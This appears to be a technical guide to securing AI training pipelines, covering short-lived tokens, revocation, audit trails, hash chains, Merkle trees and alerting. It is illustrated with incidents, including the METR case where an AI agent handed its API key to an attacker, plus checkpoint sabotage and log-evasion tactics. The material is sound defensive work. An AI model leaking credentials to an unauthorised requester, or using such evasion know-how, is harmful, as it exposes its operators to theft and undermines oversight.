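| Audience (aud) | The cluster made the token for this service | Another service that received the token could use it to act as the job |
| Expiry (exp) | The time has not passed | A token from last month's log would still work |

The returned access token has the token service as its issuer and the data store as its audience. Its only permission is to read the training set, and it might expire after 15 minutes.

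*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard format for this request and reply. Its example token lasts one minute. Under the standard, a single request for several permissions at several services covers every permission at every service. If the training job makes one request for read and write access to the data store and the model store, it gets four permissions, including one to overwrite its own training data. It needs only two of them, so it should make two requests. The paper also recommends that the token service authenticate whoever makes the request, because otherwise a thief can exchange one stolen token for others.

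The job no longer has a stored key, but the cluster still has the private key that signs identity tokens. Someone who copied that key could sign a token for any job and so use the permissions of all of them. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has had a stable option to use an external service for signing, so the key need not be on the cluster's own servers.

### Cloud roles, clusters and package registries

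AWS, Amazon's cloud, exchanges a program's identity token for a session, meaning temporary use of a role, as AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains. Sessions last an hour by default, but the program can request anything from 15 minutes up to a maximum that an administrator sets, which can be as long as 12 hours. The program can also send a list of permissions with the request, and the session then gets only the role's permissions that are on the list. This limits the damage if the session's token leaks, but it doesn't restrain an intruder inside the job, who can request a session without the list and get all of the role's permissions.

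Build systems can also use credentials that expire. A GitHub Actions job can get a cloud token that, according to GitHub, is valid only for that job. The cloud provider decides whether to issue the token by checking the job's subject, a field that normally contains the repository and branch the code came from. If an outsider's pull request started the job, the subject ends in "pull_request" instead, so a rule that accepts only the main branch will refuse it. A rule that checks only the owner's name is much weaker because it accepts every repository in the organisation, including forgotten test projects.

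Names are risky in such rules because they can be reused. If a company gives up its GitHub name, someone else may register it, create a repository with the old name and get the old subject. To prevent this, repositories created after 15 July 2026 have permanent ID numbers in their subjects, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*. Older repositories keep the previous format unless the owner opts in, renames the repository or transfers it.

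Gu and colleagues found a similar weakness at Hugging Face. An attacker could register a name that a company was likely to want, create a private app under it, obtain a token valid for 24 hours, and then delete the app and the account. If the company registered the name and created the same app before the token expired, the attacker could use the token to access the app. The attacker could repeat these steps to always have a valid token. Guessing names was practical because about half the organisations with apps on Hugging Face had the same name as an organisation on GitHub.

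Kubernetes tokens used to last forever. Since version 1.22, clusters have issued tokens with a nominal lifetime of an hour, but many clusters give jobs tokens that last far longer. Gardener, a system for managing Kubernetes clusters, documents a setting, on by default, that extends automatically supplied tokens to as much as a year so that older programs don't fail. A sample token in Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* expires 365 days after its issue. Tenable advises switching the extension setting off, because a stolen token could otherwise remain valid for a long time. Administrators can check the lifetime of a real token by subtracting its issue time from its expiry time.

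A company that trains on both its own machines and rented ones may have no single platform that can verify every job's identity. SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity in such mixed systems, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a helper program on each machine first proves to a central server which machine it is on, using evidence that might be a document from the cloud provider or a private key in a security chip. When a job later requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system to identify the process, its user account and the file it runs from. It compares these details with entries that administrators have registered and returns a signed identity document if they match. SPIFFE stresses that the job itself needs no secret to make the request.

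The registered facts have to be specific. If administrators register only the user account "research", any program a researcher starts under that account gets the training job's identity.

Package registries use the same exchange for software releases and call it trusted publishing. A maintainer tells PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub signs an identity token for it. PyPI checks the token's claims against the registration and returns an upload token that works for that package and expires after 15 minutes. The build system then has no permanent upload key for a malicious build step to steal.

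Old upload keys remain valid until the maintainer deletes them, so an attacker with a key from years ago can still publish a package after the project adopts trusted publishing. Anyone who can edit the registered workflow can also publish.

### How much a short lifetime helps

CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* notes that expiry stops a thief from reusing a stolen key. Expiry helps less if the thief acts quickly.

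Suppose a token lasts L hours and someone steals it at a random moment during that time. The time it has left is equally likely to be anything between 0 and L. If the thief first uses it d hours later, it works only if more than d hours were left. The chance of that is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is greater than L.

After a delay of 4.5 hours, as in the LiteLLM case described later, a one-hour token has always expired. A twelve-hour token has a 62.5% chance (1 − 4.5/12) of still working, and a key that nobody revokes always works.

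| Delay before first use | 15-minute token | One-hour token | 12-hour token | Key nobody revokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 50% | 96% | 100% |
| 4.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The formula somewhat underestimates the risk for tokens that a platform renews early. Kubernetes replaces a token after 80% of its lifetime, so the copy in the job's file always has at least a fifth of its time left. A 12-hour token therefore has between 2.4 and 12 hours left when stolen, and the chance that it survives a 4.5-hour delay is 7.5/9.6, or 78%. The chance is even higher if a malicious package steals the token when the job starts, because the token is new.

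Short lifetimes work best against slow thieves, such as people who search old logs or buy stolen keys, and there are many of them. Business Standard reported in August 2026 that attackers were collecting long-lived keys to AI services and selling access at a discount, and that some companies had lost millions of dollars before they noticed. In the same article, the security company CloudSEK observed that a malicious package may disappear within minutes while the credentials it copied remain usable for weeks or months.

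As the top row of the table shows, expiry does little against an automated thief, because a program that steals a token can use it within seconds. Copying the 63 gigabytes of Soofi S takes 8.4 minutes over a one-gigabit connection, so a thief who starts immediately with a one-hour token has enough time in 86% of cases, provided the token permits reading the weights. Expiry also doesn't change what a token permits, so a one-minute token that can delete a dataset is still dangerous, because a deletion command takes less than a minute.

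An intruder who runs code inside a job can request new tokens just as the job does, so the intruder's access lasts as long as the intrusion, and perhaps one token lifetime longer. In a 50-day training run, that could be 50 days, even with 15-minute tokens. The only limits on such an intruder are the job's permissions and how soon somebody notices.

### Bound tokens and revocation

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, and copies end up in unexpected places such as server logs. Hugging Face passed some tokens to apps in web addresses, and common web servers log every address they receive. Gu and colleagues found such tokens in the logs of 15 of 1,807 public apps with a remote-editing mode switched on. An attacker could have used the tokens to change the apps' code.

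If a token is bound to a key, a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without that key. The job creates a private key and a matching public key, and sends the public key with its request for a token. The token service puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The job then has to sign each request to the data store with the private key, and the data store refuses any request whose signature doesn't match the fingerprint.

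An attacker who can read the job's files may find the private key next to the token and copy both. Storing the key in a security chip that never releases it prevents the attacker from copying the key and ties the token to one machine. An attacker on that machine can still make requests through the chip, but only while they have access to the machine.

Kubernetes also calls its tokens bound, but in the sense that each token is tied to the existence of a job. The token contains the machine's name, but the central server doesn't check that name when someone uses the token, so a copy works from elsewhere for as long as the job exists.

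This kind of binding helps with revocation, which means cancelling a token before it expires. Kubernetes has no command to cancel one of these tokens directly, so an administrator deletes the job instead, and the central server starts rejecting its tokens within 60 seconds of the job's deletion time. This is reasonable for a small cleaning job, but a training run on hundreds of processors would have to restart from its last checkpoint.

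Deleting a job does not invalidate its token at services that check tokens by themselves. Such a service checks only the signature and the claims, which remain valid until the token expires. If an administrator deletes a job five minutes after it received a one-hour token, the service will accept that token for another 55 minutes. Checking every token with the central server prevents this, but it delays each request, and work stops whenever the server is down. A sensible compromise is to check with the server before releasing model weights and to rely on expiry for less sensitive data.

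Jones and colleagues point out that exchanging one token for another creates no close link between the two. Deleting the job on the cluster therefore leaves its 12-hour Amazon session running. An administrator can add a rule to the Amazon role that blocks every session that began before a certain time, but this also interrupts legitimate jobs until they request new sessions.

The storage token Microsoft leaked was a type that is especially hard to revoke. Wiz explains that Azure has no list of these tokens because users sign them on their own computers. Cancelling one requires replacing the key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. Azure has better alternatives. Administrators can tie tokens to a policy on the server and withdraw that policy later, or have users sign with their own identity, which limits a token's life to seven days.

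### Supplying a long training run

A 1,200-hour run like that of Soofi S can use one-hour tokens if something renews them. On Kubernetes, software on each machine requests a new token when the old one reaches 80% of its lifetime or is 24 hours old, whichever comes first. With one-hour tokens, that happens every 48 minutes, or 1,500 times over the run.

The new token replaces the old one in the job's file, but the training program has to reread the file to get it. A program that reads the file only at the start works for an hour and then fails, and a ten-minute test won't reveal the fault. The Kubernetes documentation suggests rereading the file every five minutes or so. A team can check for the fault by running a small job for an hour with 15-minute tokens.

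Cloud sessions also need renewal. According to AWS's *durationSeconds*, a program that uses one role to obtain another gets a session of at most one hour, even if the second role normally allows twelve. A training job that reaches its data through an intermediate role must therefore renew its session every hour.

Some token renewals will fail during a long run. Suppose a run uses 64 machines, and each renews its own one-hour token 1,500 times. That makes 96,000 requests, so a token service that fails once in 10,000 requests will fail about ten times.

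If a renewal fails, the job can keep retrying until the old token expires. When renewal starts at 80% of the token's lifetime, that leaves 12 minutes for a one-hour token and 2.4 hours for a 12-hour token. A half-hour outage at the token service would therefore stop a job with one-hour tokens but not one with 12-hour tokens. Renewing at half the lifetime gives the one-hour token 30 minutes for retries, but increases renewals per machine from 1,500 to 2,400. Renewing earlier is usually better than switching to 12-hour tokens.

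The program's next step should depend on the error. AWS advises retrying a limited number of times if the identity provider does not respond, and getting a new identity token if the old one has expired. AWS also returns an error when a claim is rejected. The program should then stop retrying and alert a person, because someone may have deliberately revoked the claim.

Training can continue for a while without a valid token, because the processors need one only to read data or save a checkpoint. If the job keeps the next few hours' data on local disks and stores checkpoints there until it can upload them, a short outage doesn't interrupt training. If the data runs out, the job can save its state and pause. The local copies need the same protection as the originals. Giving the job a permanent key as a fallback, as some teams will be tempted to do, would let a thief steal that key and ignore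 the tokens.

A training run is safer with separate tokens for reading data and writing checkpoints. Every machine reads data throughout the run, but only the processes that save checkpoints need to write, and only occasionally. The reading token can be valid only at the data store, and the writing token can allow adding files to checkpoint storage but not changing or deleting them. Someone who steals a reading token from a data-loading program then cannot use it to access the checkpoints.

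The writing token can also be valid for much less time. If the job saves a checkpoint every four hours and requests a 15-minute token each time, it has a valid writing token for about 6% of the run. Restarting after a crash requires reading a checkpoint, so the start-up program should get a third token for that and discard it once training resumes.

### Temporary access for people

With temporary elevated access, a person works with ordinary permissions and asks for more when a task requires it. A researcher investigating a sudden drop in scores might ask to read one checkpoint for three hours and cite the fault report number as the reason. A rule can approve harmless requests immediately, while the asset's owner decides on sensitive ones. Once the request is approved, the access service issues a three-hour token for that checkpoint and records the request, the reason and who approved it.

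Expiring credentials help mainly because the account has nothing valuable to steal most of the time. A researcher who needs the finished weights for three hours twice a month uses them for 72 hours a year. Standing access would expose the weights to anyone who took over the account for all 8,760 hours, about 120 times as long. With expiring credentials, an attacker can still request access from the account, but must invent a plausible reason and may also have to convince another person. This protection fails if approvers receive fifty requests a day and stop reading them, so it is better to approve harmless requests automatically and have people review only the few that remain.

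A token that expires ends access without a separate removal step. Some systems instead add a person to a privileged group and schedule a program to remove them later. If that program fails, the person keeps the access and has no reason to report the failure.

Some access can outlast the approved period. A researcher with three hours' access who opens a 12-hour cloud session in the last minute has access for almost 15 hours. The service that issues sessions should limit each one to the time left in the approved period. The researcher might also use the temporary access to create a permanent key, which would keep working afterwards. Temporary roles should not include permission to create credentials or to grant permissions to others.

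Requests for short-lived credentials depend on the login system and the token service, and either may be down when somebody urgently needs access to repair it. Organisations therefore keep one or two emergency "break-glass" accounts that work without the usual systems. Their credentials have to be permanent, so they need physical protection. A company might put a hardware login key in one safe and its PIN in another, with different people in charge of each. Any use of the account should alert people outside the team that uses it. Afterwards, someone replaces the credentials and checks whether the user's actions fit the stated emergency.

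An emergency account needs permission to restore the login and token services, but not to read weights or training data. It is still very powerful, because whoever controls the token service can issue a token for anything. The company should practice opening the account once or twice a year, so that staff don't first discover a forgotten PIN or an outdated login key during an outage.

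## Recording actions in an audit trail

Nobody can check how someone used an emergency account, or any other identity in the pipeline, unless the systems recorded it. A useful audit trail needs enough detail to reconstruct events, protection from the people and programs it covers, and someone who notices when an event makes no sense.

### What to record

Control AU-3 in NIST's *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5* (2020), a catalogue of security controls, sets the minimum content of an audit record. As worded in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, each record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved.

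In AI development, an audit record should also include the hash of the dataset version a job read, because a dataset may have had 40 versions under the same name. The record should name the researcher who started the job as well as the service account it ran under, since an investigator will want to talk to that researcher. If the action needed approval, the record should also identify that approval.

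Machine-learning teams already log a great deal, mostly to see how well their models perform. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers 85 GitHub projects whose developers had shown some concern for privacy, fairness, security or similar aims. The developers often used software libraries for these purposes but didn't log the resulting measurements, such as the two numbers that express how much a model may reveal about any one training record. Experiment trackers also leave out information needed for security. Their graphs show that run 7 had a lower error than run 6, but not that someone changed the data mixture in between.

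| Stage | Events to record | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning data | New files, changes to filters | Source, licence, filter version, number of documents removed |
| Labelling | New and changed answers | Labeller, batch, previous answer |
| Training | Job starts, dataset reads, changes to settings | Hashes of code, settings and data; who started the job |
| Saving checkpoints | Writes, reads, deletions | Training step, hash of the file |
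| Fine-tuning | Reads of base weights, changes to the reward model | Hashes of both models and the tuning data |
| Evaluation | Reads of test questions, new and changed scores | Model hash, test version, previous score |
| Storing the model | Reads, copies, replacements | Bytes sent, destination |
| Release | Approvals, publication | Approver, hash of the published file |

Teams tend to record changes and omit reads, which are far more numerous. But copying a model's weights is a read, so a trail without reads can't show that someone stole them. Refused requests are also useful to record, because an intruder often doesn't know what a stolen credential gives access to and has to try things that its owner would not. Changes to permissions need recording too. If an intruder grants an account access to a file, reads it and withdraws the grant five minutes later, the access table looks the same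 as before.

For an AI agent, the record should also link to the agent's instructions and messages, since the action alone may not explain why the agent took it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for example, examined how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face in July 2026.

### One complete record

Suppose the training job from the earlier token example opens its dataset five seconds after receiving its identity token. The data store might write this record:

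```
{
  "record": 48211907,
  "time": "2026-09-21T14:13:25Z",
  "identity": "system:serviceaccount:model-a:training-job",
  "job": "train-run-07",
  "started_by": "researcher-14",
  "source": "training-cluster, machine 22",
  "action": "read",
  "asset": "training-set, file 00316",
  "version": "sha256:9f2c41d8 (shortened)",
  "bytes": 1000000000,
  "result": "allowed",
  "approval": "change-5521",
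  "token_id": "7c03e1"
}
```

The store has the time, file, version and result, and it can get the identity and job name from the token if the token service copies them there. It lacks the names of the people who started and approved the job. The cluster's scheduler has that information, so the team must either add it to the token or look it up later by job name. The lookup works only if nobody reuses job names.

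The last field contains an identifier for the token, not the token itself, so someone who reads the log can't use it to open the dataset. The token service records the same identifier when it issues the token, which lets an investigator trace the read back to the rule that allowed it. The record numbers are consecutive, so a gap means a record is missing. The time is in UTC, and all machines should synchronise their clocks, because if one clock runs ten minutes slow, a read may seem to have happened before the job started.

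Commercial audit logs are often simpler. Each entry in Mistral AI's *Audit logs* has a time, an actor, an event and a target. The actor can be a person, an API key (a key that lets programs use a service) or the system itself.

The storage needed to log reads depends mainly on the size of the files. A run on 27 trillion tokens, like that of Soofi S, reads 108 terabytes if each token takes four bytes. If the data is in one-gigabyte files, the run makes 108,000 reads, and the log takes up 54 megabytes at 500 bytes per record. With 100-kilobyte files, the run makes 1.08 billion reads and the log takes up 540 gigabytes. A team that finds read logging too expensive may be able to fix this by packing its data into larger files.

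### Reads that cloud services don't log by default

The three largest cloud providers record changes to permissions automatically, but in most cases customers have to switch on the recording of reads.

On Amazon's cloud, the default log covers events that create, change or delete resources. According to AWS's *WKLD.07*, it omits reads and writes of individual files in the storage service, and customers should turn on logging of these for any storage that holds sensitive data. AWS's *Logging data events* says this logging costs extra, but customers can use filters to record only the events they need. A team could log every read of finished weights and skip reads of public web text.

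Microsoft's cloud, Azure, works similarly. It logs administrative activity automatically, but Microsoft states that customers must set up the collection of resource logs, which include reads of stored files.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that logs of data access are off by default for everything except BigQuery, its database for large-scale analysis. Customers can't switch off the log of administrative changes. Google also logs when it denies access because of a security policy violation, but when a person tries to read something without permission, the record may omit their email address. Google doesn't log access to public files, so if someone makes a private dataset public by mistake, the log shows the change but not who downloaded the data afterwards.

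An administrator can also exempt chosen identities from logging. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* suggests this for internal test accounts, whose reads then leave no record. An intruder with administrator rights could exempt a stolen account. The list of exemptions is part of the access policy, and Google always logs changes to that policy, so an alert on new exemptions would reveal the change.

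Many developers also keep models on Hugging Face. Its *Audit Logs*, a feature of its paid team plans, record events such as changes to members, access tokens, stored secrets and settings, but not file downloads. Its *Download Analytics* shows how many bytes each member has downloaded and the date of the last download, but not which files or repositories. If a member who usually downloads one gigabyte a month downloads 64, an administrator can see the increase but can't tell whether the member downloaded the company's unreleased model or a public one. For an additional fee, Hugging Face exports a log of individual requests for an organisation's published models and datasets, but the log doesn't identify who made each request.

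### Making tampering visible

NIST addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about erased traces by calling for audit records to be kept on a separate physical system or component. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* explains that an intruder who compromises the audited system then doesn't automatically get its records too.

A separate cloud account can hold the audit trail. The pipeline's systems may add records to this logging account but not read, change or delete them. The pipeline's administrators have no permissions there, and the people who run the logging account have none in the pipeline. An intruder then has to compromise both groups to alter data and remove the evidence. The account that manages all the others could still override this separation, so its actions need especially close attention.

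The logging account should use append-only storage, where new records can be added but existing ones can't be changed or deleted until a set date. Open Security Architecture's copy of NIST's controls lists hardware that can write each record only once. The older wording on STIG Viewer distinguishes such hardware from a USB drive with a write-protection switch, since anyone holding the drive can move the switch back. Some cloud storage has the same weakness because an administrator can remove its deletion lock, so the lock protects records against accidents but not against that administrator.

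An intruder who can't delete old records may still be able to stop new ones by switching off logging in the pipeline. To detect this, each system can send a test record every minute, and the logging account can alert someone if two or three fail to arrive.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes changes detectable even if someone gets past the storage controls. The logging system computes a hash for each record from the record's own contents and the previous record's hash:

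hash *n* = SHA-256(record *n*, hash *n* − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard method that produces a 32-byte hash from an input of any length. If someone alters record 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash changes, and so do the 500 hashes after it. Deleting a record from the middle or swapping two records also changes the hashes that follow.

An intruder with full control of the log can recompute all those hashes in less than a second, and the altered chain will look valid. Cutting off the last 50 records also leaves a valid chain. The chain only helps if someone regularly copies the latest hash to a place the intruder can't change, such as another company's server. An auditor can then recompute the chain up to that point and compare the two hashes.

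The time between copies of the hash determines how many recent records an intruder can rewrite. In a pipeline with 10 million events a day, hourly copies leave up to about 417,000 records unprotected. Copying the hash every minute reduces this to about 7,000 and adds little data, since each copy is 32 bytes.

### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a hash chain takes a lot of data. To check the first record in a log of about a million, an auditor also needs every later record, which comes to over 500 megabytes at 500 bytes per record. This exposes all of those records to the auditor, even though only one needed checking.

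A Merkle tree solves both problems. The logging system hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. The root depends on every record, so it is the hash to copy elsewhere.

Suppose an auditor has a trusted copy of the root and wants to check that record 3 belongs to a log of eight records.

1. The auditor hashes record 3.
2. The log's operator supplies the hash of record 4. The auditor combines the two and gets the hash for records 3 and 4.
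3. The operator supplies the hash for records 1 and 2, from which the auditor gets the hash for records 1 to 4.
4. The operator supplies the hash for records 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the last result and compares the outcome with the root.

If they match, record 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor has it. To fake a match, a dishonest operator would have to find a different record that produces the same root, which is not practical with SHA-256.

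The proof took three hashes because halving eight records three times leaves one. A proof for a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) records needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof.

| Records in the log | Hashes needed, at most | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 2^20, about a million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 10 million (one day in the example) | 24 | 768 bytes |
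| 3.65 billion (one year) | 32 | 1,024 bytes |

The operator can also prove, with a similarly small number of hashes, that today's log contains all of yesterday's records unchanged. An outside auditor can therefore check this every day without receiving the log. For a team that only wants to check its own records from time to time, a hash chain is simpler and works just as well.

### What hashes can't reveal

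Both methods protect a record only after it enters the log. If read logging is off, an intruder can copy the weights and every hash in the log will still be correct. A matching root shows that nobody has changed the recorded events, but it doesn't show that every event was recorded.

Records can also be false from the start. If a training job writes its own record of which dataset it used, an intruder who controls the job can train on a poisoned version and report the hash of the clean one. The tree will then preserve the false report. Signatures and records of a model's provenance have the same limitation. On 21 October 2026, the release pipeline of LiteLLM (2026), a program that passes requests on to many AI providers, built and signed a malicious version of its own software.

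It is safer for the data store to record reads than for the job to report them. Comparing records from independent systems also helps. If the data store recorded reads with 1,501 different tokens during a run, but the token service recorded issuing only 1,500, then either a record is missing or somebody has forged a token. If the network equipment counted 63 gigabytes leaving the model store on a night when the store recorded no reads, the store's log is incomplete. An intruder would have to falsify both systems' records consistently to avoid detection.

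### From records to alerts

Nobody can read 10 million records a day, so programs have to select the suspicious ones. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) and agencies in the United States and other countries list a strategy for detecting threats as one of four essentials of logging, along with a logging policy, central collection and protection of the records.

Selecting which events to review is difficult because malicious events are so rare. Suppose 20 of a day's 10 million events are malicious, and a detection program flags 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless events, reviewers will have about 1,000 false alarms to sort through to find those 18.

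- False alerts: 9,999,980 × 0.0001, or about 1,000
- Real alerts: 18
- Share of alerts that are real: 18 ÷ 1,018, or about 1.8%

At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take 170 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people. In practice the staff would check a few and start ignoring the rest.

Even if the program flagged all 20 malicious events, the share of real alerts would rise only to 2%. For half the alerts to be real, the program could raise only 18 false alerts a day, or about one for every 556,000 harmless events. Adjusting a single rule is unlikely to achieve that, so teams need other ways to separate real attacks from noise.

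An intrusion usually produces several unusual events under one identity, while false alerts are more scattered. Suppose the 1,000 daily false alerts fall at random on 2,000 identities, an average of half an alert each. The chance that a given identity gets five or more in a day is about 0.017%, so a rule that requires five alerts in a day would wrongly flag an identity about once every three days. An intruder who caused all 18 real alerts from one account would still far exceed that threshold.

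In practice, false alerts tend to cluster. A researcher starting a new project may trigger 30 in one afternoon by opening unfamiliar datasets. Intruders can stay below the alert threshold by working slowly or using several accounts. It helps to look for particular sequences of actions as well as totals. A new permission, a first-ever read of a checkpoint and a large transfer to an outside address may each be harmless, but all three within an hour warrant a phone call.

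**Decoy credentials.** A decoy is a key that looks real but that no person or program has any reason to use. A team might put one in a notebook or settings file and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The key needs no permissions, so the attempt is refused, which is another reason to record refusals. Almost every alert is worth investigating, except those caused by the company's own security scanners or a curious engineer.

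Decoy keys work well against automated attacks, which collect and test every key they find. Someone who finds nine real keys and one decoy but tries only three at random has a 30% chance of triggering the alert. An intruder who already has a working login and needs no other key will never trigger it.

**Spending limits.** A thief who wants computing power or access to AI models has to use a lot of it, which costs money. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) describes a three-developer team in Mexico that normally paid Google about $180 a month. After someone obtained its key, the team received a bill for $82,314, mostly from two days of use. One developer argued that cloud providers should automatically stop such an extreme increase. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

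If the charges accrued evenly, that bill grew by about $1,700 an hour. A limit of $1,800, ten times the normal monthly cost, would have stopped the thief after little more than an hour. A spending alert at the same level would have helped only if somebody had seen it and acted quickly. Spending limits don't stop a thief who copies one file. A firm limit can also stop legitimate work, so a long training run needs a limit based on its own budget.

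### The METR key theft

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, so it uses them unusually heavily. On 31 August, it published an account of how attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used it for three weeks without anyone noticing (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal virtual machine rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made it reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. An AI model had written much of the app, and a fault in it silently switched off the login check, so anyone could use the app for several days. The machine held a key to METR's general account for public models.

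METR suspects that the attacker found the app by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. These lists may have come from the public logs of website certificates, which are Merkle trees. The attacker then asked an agent for its key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added their own login key to the machine so that they could return.

Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money.

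METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff were used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens and to strange error messages about usage limits, since many of these messages don't reflect heavy use. Not all users could see on its internal dashboard which requests had hit those limits. And because the credits were free, there was no bill to attract attention and no way to set a spending limit on the key.

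The first reason is the most useful to AI developers, whose normal work also looks like abuse. A sudden jump in use would be alarming at an accounting firm, but at METR it could mean a large evaluation had started. A rule based on volume alone would have raised false alerts whenever staff tested a new model.

Linking each request to a planned job, as well as to an account, would probably have been more effective. If each evaluation had its own key, or attached its name to every request, staff could have added up the use from known evaluations and compared it with the total. The attacker's $29,000 a day would have appeared as unexplained use.

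METR discovered the theft when staff realised that the increase was not part of an evaluation. They traced the theft to the researcher's machine, withdrew all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine, and wiped the laptop after copying its contents for investigation. An outside security firm, Calif, checked the findings. METR found no compromise beyond the one key.

Least privilege limited the harm because the researcher, and therefore the attacker, had no access to confidential data or unreleased models. METR has since restricted the use of its credentials on outside machines and introduced security reviews for apps that researchers make public. It also added spending alerts where possible, began monitoring for unusual key use, and worked to remove uninformative alerts.

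A second incident, in May, shows how logs help after an attack. METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, and a bug made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some from non-public models that should not have been in the database. An independent security researcher reported the bug. Attackers probing METR's systems in the same period had tried the same entry point, so METR needed to know whether they had got in. It found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data. That finding is only as reliable as the records behind it, and METR has since extended its logging of database queries and API use.

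### Secrets and personal data in logs

A log can itself leak credentials. In March 2026, LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) described how its software had written customers' keys into logs as plain text. Customers can add checks, called guardrails, to requests and answers. If a guardrail returned the entire request instead of only the check's result, LiteLLM logged all of it, including the part that carries the key. Administrators could then see the key in the spending log, and so could anyone with access to the system that collected performance data.

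The fault gave outsiders no access, but anyone who could read the logs could also use any keys recorded in them. LiteLLM advised customers to install the corrected version, replace any keys that might have been logged, and restrict who could read the logs.

One way to keep secrets out of an audit trail is to search each record for them and remove them before saving it, but that requires knowing what every secret looks like. Braintrust, whose tools trace the behaviour of AI applications, chose a safer method after its software had recorded customers' credentials. The corrected version records only fields on a list of those known to be safe. A new type of credential then stays out of the log by default, just as a new dataset stays closed under deny by default. However, a useful new field will also be missing until somebody adds it to the list.

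Logs also contain personal data, since they show who worked on what and when. A log that includes the text people type into a model may reveal far more. A good compromise is to log an identifier and keep the content elsewhere under stricter permissions. Anthropic does this in the audit logs that organisations using its Claude models can export. These logs contain identifiers for chats and projects but not their titles or contents.

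A company may later have to delete somebody's personal data from an append-only log, which cannot be edited. The usual solution is to record a random code instead of the name and keep the list that links codes to names in a separate, editable place. Deleting a person's line from that list makes their records anonymous, or nearly so, while the log's hashes remain valid. A hash of the name would not be a good substitute for a random code, because anyone with a staff list could hash every name on it and find the match.

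### How long to keep records and who may read them

Records are useful only if they still exist when somebody discovers the problem. The storage token that Microsoft leaked was public for 1,069 days. With logs that go back 90 days, as Hugging Face's download figures do, an investigator would have had no record of the first 979 days. Anthropic's export covers 180 days, which would have left out the first 889.

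Ten million records a day, at 500 bytes each, take up five gigabytes, or about 1.8 terabytes a year before compression, so storage is not the main obstacle to keeping records longer. A team could keep three months of records in a form that is quick to search and move older ones to cheaper storage. It is sensible to keep records of training data, code and weights for at least as long as anyone uses the model, because signs of poisoning may appear only years after training. Records of people's logins and working hours can have a shorter limit, because they become less useful much sooner and keeping them reduces privacy.

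Few people need to read the full audit trail, and it would help an intruder plan a theft because it shows where the valuable files are, which accounts use them and when. Google Cloud therefore has two roles for reading logs. The basic role covers administrative changes and denied requests, while reading logs of data access normally requires the more powerful role. Even someone with Google's broad "Editor" role can't read data access logs without it.

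Researchers can have access to the records of their own jobs, which they need to find faults. Investigators need to search all the records, but they don't need permission to change the pipeline. Their searches and exports should also be logged, and preferably another team should check those logs. Hugging Face, for instance, logs each export of an organisation's audit log but leaves that event out of the default view, so an administrator has to know to look for it.

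## Protecting data and models from tampering

An audit trail can show who altered a dataset, but a model may already have been trained on the altered data before anyone checks. Developers therefore also restrict who can make changes and have each stage of the pipeline check its inputs before using them. These measures work best against outsiders with a stolen credential. They do less against people with permission to make changes, and almost nothing against text that an attacker publishes on the web before anyone collects it.

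### Restricting and reviewing changes

In the example access table, only one identity can write to each asset. Anyone who can edit a program's code or settings can also use its permissions, so the code and settings need as much protection as the data.

Ordinary software development has a good set of rules for this in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way from programmer to user. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November 2025, adding levels for source code. At the top level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the line of development that releases come from.

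Some details make the review rule harder to evade. Approval covers only the final version, so editing a change after approval requires a new review. An approval also applies in only one place, so settings that a colleague approved for a small experiment need another review before the main training run uses them. If somebody switches the rule off for even one change, the project can no longer claim that the rule has applied continuously and must start counting again from a later version.

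Data is harder to review than code. A colleague can read 40 changed lines of code, but not 200,000 new documents. They can instead check a random sample of the text and a summary of how many documents came from each source and labeller and how many the filter removed.

It also helps to keep every version of a dataset and identify the version in the training settings by its hash. A name like "latest" is risky because anyone who can change what it points to can change the training data without touching the approved settings. Teams sometimes have to delete old versions, for instance to comply with privacy law. SLSA allows removals from a project's history only for legal or privacy reasons, and recommends that they require an administrator and at least one other trusted person.

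A reward function, the code that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, is usually short enough to review line by line. If it subtracts 0.2 points for every unsupported claim, changing the minus sign to a plus would teach the model to make more such claims, but a reviewer who compares the two versions can see the change. If a reward model produces the score instead, the reviewer sees only a file of numbers, as with a checkpoint. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), mentions in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that interns have sabotaged other interns' training by altering a checkpoint from which the job then restarted.

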